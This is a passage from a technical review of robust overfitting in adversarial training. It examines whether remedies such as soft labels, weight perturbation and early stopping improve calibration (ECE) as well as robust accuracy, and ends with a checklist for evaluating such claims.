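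Experiments with random labels support a similar conclusion. When Lee and colleagues gave random labels to the 5,000 hardest images, final robust accuracy fell only from 46.07% to 45.67%. Removing those images raised it to 48.81%. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports the same test on a set of images it classes as unlearnable. The network fitted almost all of their random labels under attack, and its robust test accuracy declined just as it did with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of learnable images had a very different effect. The damage therefore seems to come from memorising the hard images, whether or not their labels are correct. A soft label would then help because memorising the image would lower the training loss by less, even if the label is a poor estimate of the image's true class probabilities.

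Other recent methods still use a separate teacher. *CARD* (2026) updates a pretrained teacher during distillation, using the student's predictions as feedback. On CIFAR-100, updating the teacher raised the student's AutoAttack accuracy by 0.27 points compared with further training with an unchanged teacher. A gain this small needs repeated runs to confirm.

*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) gives hard classes sharper labels and easy classes softer ones, which appears to contradict DPLS. However, it has a different aim, which is to reduce the differences in robustness between classes. The two rules can still conflict in practice because the hardest CIFAR-10 images are concentrated in certain classes. Lee and colleagues nevertheless report that DPLS improved robustness on both the easy and the hard classes.

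## Whether less overfitting brings better calibration

Soft labels, weight averaging and extra data can all help a network stay robust until the end of adversarial training, and several of these remedies also limit its confidence. They could therefore improve calibration, but that depends on how confidence compares with accuracy on the same inputs, and most studies of robust overfitting report only accuracy.

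High confidence on training adversaries can't replace the missing measurements of confidence on test images. At the end of Stutz and colleagues' plain adversarial training, the network typically gave the correct class a probability of 0.84 on training adversaries, but it also classified 89% of them correctly. It classified only 37% of attacked test images correctly, so similar confidence there would be far too high.

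### ECE at the best and last checkpoints

Yu and colleagues, in their work on SGLR, appear to be the only ones to have compared expected calibration error (ECE) under attack at both checkpoints, with and without a remedy for overfitting. With standard training, ECE under ten-step PGD rose late in training from 0.18 to 0.43, and SGLR prevented this rise.

The same figures also include early stopping, which keeps the best checkpoint. It cut the ECE by more than half under PGD and from 0.39 to 0.07 under Square Attack, where it did much better than SGLR.

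Part of the rise in ECE comes from the fall in accuracy. The standard network's accuracy under twenty-step PGD dropped from 50.7% to 41.4%. If the network was overconfident in every confidence group, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy, which puts mean confidence at about 0.69 for the best checkpoint and 0.84 for the last. About 9 of the 25 points by which ECE rose would then come from lost accuracy and 16 from added confidence. This split is rough because the accuracies and the ECE come from slightly different attacks. Still, a remedy that preserves accuracy should improve calibration under attack somewhat, even if it doesn't change confidence.

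Late training could have the opposite effect on clean images. Yu and colleagues' plots show confidence rising on these images too, while accuracy on them rose slightly, from 80.7% to 82.4%. Many robust networks are underconfident on clean images. If this network was also underconfident on them at its best checkpoint, the extra confidence may at first have improved its calibration. This is a guess, because the ECE comparison covers only attacked images.

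Yu and colleagues also caution that they measured calibration over the whole dataset, not image by image. Suppose a network predicts both cats and dogs with confidence 0.6, and is right on 90% of the cats and 30% of the dogs. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 60% and its ECE is zero, even though its confidence is too low for cats and too high for dogs.

There is even less evidence for the other remedies. Wu, Wang and Chen supported ADR's calibration with entropy histograms but did not report ECE. The only argument that adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) improves calibration is indirect. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) tracks calibration error and the sharpness of the loss through training, and notes that methods which penalise sharpness have also improved confidence estimates. AWP penalises sharpness, so it might do the same for attacked images, but testing this would require measuring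 calibration at its best and last checkpoints.

### An invented pair of checkpoints

The numbers in this example are invented, and all of them refer to attacked test images. The gap is mean confidence minus accuracy.

| Network | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoint | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Last checkpoint | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Last checkpoint after temperature scaling | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0 |
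| Remedy that preserves accuracy only | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Remedy with very soft labels | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 |

Temperature scaling eliminates the calibration gap at the last checkpoint. By this measure, the rescaled network is better calibrated than the best checkpoint, but it still misclassifies 57% of the attacked images.

The last two rows show the reverse. Both remedies prevent the fall in accuracy, but one leaves the network badly overconfident and the other makes it underconfident. Their robust accuracy is about equal, so reporting only that would hide the difference in calibration.

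The repair can also worsen calibration on clean images. Suppose there are ten classes, every image gets the same confidence, and the network splits the remaining probability equally among the other nine classes. Lowering the confidence from 0.80 to 0.43 then takes a temperature of about 1.87. If the same network had a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85 on clean images, that temperature would lower its clean confidence to 0.63, turning an overconfidence of 0.10 into an underconfidence of 0.22.

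Training can produce good calibration scores in a similarly unhelpful way. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training trains a network to spread its probability evenly over the classes on attacked images. In a comparison by Cheng and colleagues, this method had the best miscalibration score under PGD, close to zero, because it minimised confidence regardless of accuracy.

### Robust networks compared with ordinary ones

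Comparisons between adversarially trained and ordinary networks are more common. They usually evaluate only the finished network from each training run, so they can't show how calibration changed during training.

Grabinski and colleagues compared 71 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same architectures. The robust networks were less confident overall, especially when they were wrong. On images attacked with PGD, the ordinary networks were more confident when wrong than when right, while the robust networks' confidence still helped distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones.

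To relate such results to calibration, let $o$ be the average confidence on wrong predictions, which Grabinski and colleagues call overconfidence, and $u$ the average of one minus the confidence on correct predictions. Then

$$o \cdot P(\text{wrong}) - u \cdot P(\text{correct}) = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

When a network makes its mistakes less confidently, $o$ falls. If it also becomes less confident in its correct predictions, $u$ rises, and the right-hand side can fall below zero, meaning the network is underconfident.

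The mean ECE in each group was as follows:

| Dataset | Networks | Clean | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

The ECE of 0.67 reported for ordinary networks on clean CIFAR-10 images is hard to accept, which casts doubt on the robust networks' very large apparent advantage there. Because confidence can't exceed 1, overconfidence can add no more to the ECE than the share of wrong predictions. Most of these networks classified roughly 88% to 96% of clean images correctly, so overconfidence could account for at most about 0.12. The rest would have to come from severe underconfidence, but the study's plots show that ordinary networks had high confidence in nearly all their predictions. On CIFAR-100, robust and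 ordinary networks had almost the same ECE, both on clean images and under PGD.

Many of the robust networks had trained on extra data, while the ordinary networks they were compared with had not. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2025 comparison of 326 ImageNet networks, found that a larger training set cut calibration error by more than 40% for both convolutional networks and transformers. Some of the difference that Grabinski and colleagues attribute to adversarial training may therefore come from the extra data.

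*Beyond Accuracy* also tested their conclusion directly. On a few ResNets similar to those in their ImageNet comparison, it reproduced the earlier result, with an average ECE of 0.27 for the ordinary networks and 0.09 for the robust ones. Across 11 more varied pairs, the ordinary networks had the lower calibration error, 0.0056 compared with 0.0068 for the adversarially trained ones. This difference was significant only at a threshold of 0.2, which chance alone would pass one time in five. Over all 326 networks, adversarial robustness and calibration error had no significant correlation.

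The two sets of numbers are on different scales. The smaller ones are the geometric mean of the ECE and a second error that averages over all 1,000 classes, most of which receive almost no probability. For example, an ECE of 0.04 and a second error of 0.0008 would combine to 0.0057. One can therefore compare only the order of the networks within each pool, and that order depends on the networks included.

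Even the reproduced result may not reflect overconfidence. Ordinary ResNets of this kind misclassify roughly a quarter of ImageNet test images, so a network that was completely certain of every prediction would have an ECE of only about 0.25. The average ECE of 0.27 therefore suggests that some of the ordinary networks were underconfident.

The effect of longer ordinary training also varied with the set of models tested. Across 19 architectures, two modern training recipes lasting 600 and 300 epochs gave lower calibration errors than the usual recipes. On five ResNets, the same two recipes raised the average ECE from 0.04 to 0.08 and 0.10. The recipes differ in more than length, but these mixed results are a reason not to assume that late epochs always make confidence less reliable on clean images.

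Adversarial training improved calibration on images with everyday damage such as noise and blur. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) tested CIFAR-10 networks on such images and found that ECE tended to fall as the perturbation limit used in training grew. The best ECE was 10.5% with $\ell_2$ perturbations and 10.8% with $\ell_\infty$, or 5.8% and 6.7% after temperature scaling. The improvement over ordinary training remained after scaling, so lower overall confidence does not fully explain it.

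### Why robust networks can be underconfident

ECE doesn't show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident, so Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) dropped the absolute value from its formula in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*. The result is close to accuracy minus mean confidence, so positive values mean underconfidence. They measured it for 15 CIFAR-10 and 8 ImageNet networks from RobustBench. On clean test images, 21 of the 23 were underconfident, by 0.06 to 0.39, and the other two were at −0.01. A value near zero doesn't prove good calibration, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

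The CIFAR-10 networks averaged 0.19, the same as the mean ECE that Grabinski and colleagues found for robust networks on clean CIFAR-10 images. Both studies used networks from RobustBench, so most of the error in the earlier study was probably underconfidence as well.

Ledda and colleagues explain the underconfidence with a two-class model. Suppose a set of identical images belongs to class A with probability $z$, and a network gives A a probability of $\alpha$ on the unaltered image. When the label is A, the attack lowers the probability of A by $\beta$. When the label is B, it lowers the probability of B by the same amount. The average robust loss is

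$$-z\log(\alpha-\beta) - (1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

and it is lowest at

$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1)$$

With $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best value of $\alpha$ is 0.74, so the network should give class A a probability of 0.74 on clean images, although A is correct 90% of the time. Giving the other class more probability limits the loss under attack.

This model has unlimited data and an attack of fixed strength. A real network trains on a limited set of images and can memorise the labels of their attacked versions, which makes it confident on them. Memorisation doesn't help on new images, where its predictions must still account for the attack. Clean test images are also easier to classify than attacked ones, so accuracy on them is high and can exceed even fairly high confidence.

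A network that is underconfident on clean images can still be overconfident on attacked ones. One of the CIFAR-10 networks, a ResNet-50, classified 87% of clean images correctly and was underconfident by 9 points, so its mean confidence was about 78%. Its robust accuracy was 49%, so it would be overconfident on attacked images unless the attack lowered its mean confidence by at least 29 points. A ResNet-18 with a clean accuracy of 86% was underconfident by 39 points, so its mean confidence was about 47%. Its robust accuracy was 52%, so it could be underconfident even under attack.

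Among these networks, higher robustness did not go with better clean calibration. A WideResNet-70-16 with 66.1% robust accuracy was underconfident by 0.09, while a WideResNet-28-10 from Wang, Pang and colleagues, with 67.3%, was underconfident by 0.29. The second network had trained on generated images, which almost eliminated robust overfitting in their experiments. At least in this case, a very effective remedy for robust overfitting produced a network whose clean confidence was much too low.

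Ledda and colleagues then altered the test images to raise each network's confidence in whatever class it already predicted. Only 9 of the 23 networks became overconfident on average, because most had been so underconfident that the increase didn't make them overconfident. This result doesn't measure calibration under an ordinary attack, because this attack tries to keep the predicted class and so should hardly lower accuracy.

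Robustness and confidence can also be adjusted separately. Cheng and colleagues supplemented ordinary adversarial training with perturbations that expose underconfidence. The resulting network was as robust as one trained with PGD alone, and it was well calibrated under the added perturbations.

### Apparent robustness from extreme confidence

Poor calibration can also distort the measurement of robustness itself. Croce and Hein had traced some failures of PGD to very confident networks, whose gradients shrink towards zero. Very low confidence causes trouble too. If a network divides its logits by a temperature $T$, the gradient that most attacks on images follow is

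$$\nabla_x \ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)\,\nabla_x z_k$$

where $q_k$ is the one-hot label's probability for class $k$. A high temperature brings every probability close to $1/K$, and the factor $1/T$ shrinks the gradient. The direction also becomes less useful, because all wrong classes now count equally. The attack pushes towards all of them at once when it would do better to push towards the strongest rival. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient harms it only when rounding errors take over, but a poor direction can harm it at any size.

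Attacks on text usually change words or letters and use the resulting shifts in output probabilities to guide the search, so they have little guidance when those probabilities hardly move. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) made text classifiers extremely confident or extremely unconfident. In some cases they only changed the temperature after training, which can't alter a prediction. Even so, the overconfident classifiers appeared up to about three times as robust as before.

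Most of that gain vanished when the researchers recalibrated the outputs, attacked the recalibrated classifier and tested the resulting texts on the original one. Fitting a temperature to clean validation texts was enough for the overconfident classifiers, but for the underconfident ones the researchers had to search for the temperature at which the attack worked best. They recommend a check like this in every robustness evaluation.

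Raising the temperature during training, by contrast, improved accuracy under most attacks even after recalibration, though it slightly reduced clean accuracy. Raina and colleagues suggest that the network compensates for the high temperature by pushing its logits further apart, so an attack must shift them more to change the prediction. The experiments used text classifiers and did not track robust overfitting.

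Remedies for robust overfitting mostly lower confidence, so they are more likely to make an attack unreliable through very low confidence than very high confidence. AutoAttack is less prone to this problem than PGD alone.

PGD can also fail for reasons other than extreme confidence. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings but different random seeds. Two of the networks had accuracies of 24.4% and 28.7% under ten-step PGD, but 20.3% and 10.4%, respectively, under AutoAttack. Square Attack alone reduced the second network's accuracy to 12.2%. Because Square Attack uses no gradients, its success where PGD failed suggests gradient masking.

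Anyone choosing between these two networks by PGD accuracy would pick the wrong one. Calibration measured under PGD would also be misleading. If the second network had a mean confidence of 0.29 under both attacks, it would look well calibrated under PGD but be overconfident by about 19 percentage points under AutoAttack.

Seven of ten runs with these settings showed a similar discrepancy, but none of ten did when the researchers doubled the weight of the TRADES penalty. Li and colleagues trace the problem to the way TRADES matches the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, which can teach the network to resist the attack used in training without becoming robust.

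### Checks for a claim of joint improvement

A study that claims to improve both robustness and calibration would need to do the following:

- Compare the best and last checkpoints of the new method with those of standard adversarial training, and select the best ones on validation images. A single network from each method can't show what happened late in training.
- Report accuracy, mean confidence and ECE at each checkpoint, on clean and attacked test images. Mean confidence shows whether a network errs towards too much confidence or too little.
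- Include an early-stopped standard network with a temperature fitted on held-out images. It takes little extra computation and may already have good calibration, so a more complicated method should beat it on both counts. The new method should get a fitted temperature as well.
- Measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, and repeat the gradient-based attacks after rescaling the logits. Examples found on the rescaled network should then go back to the original.
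- State which attack produced the images for the ECE and when it stops. Square Attack stops once the predicted class changes, which tends to leave mistakes close to the border between classes. PGD can keep going and make the same mistakes more confident, so the ECE may differ even when the accuracy is the same.
- Use several random seeds and enough test images. If a perfectly calibrated network's predictions spread evenly over 15 confidence groups, chance alone gives an ECE of about 0.04 with 1,000 images and about 0.01 with 10,000.
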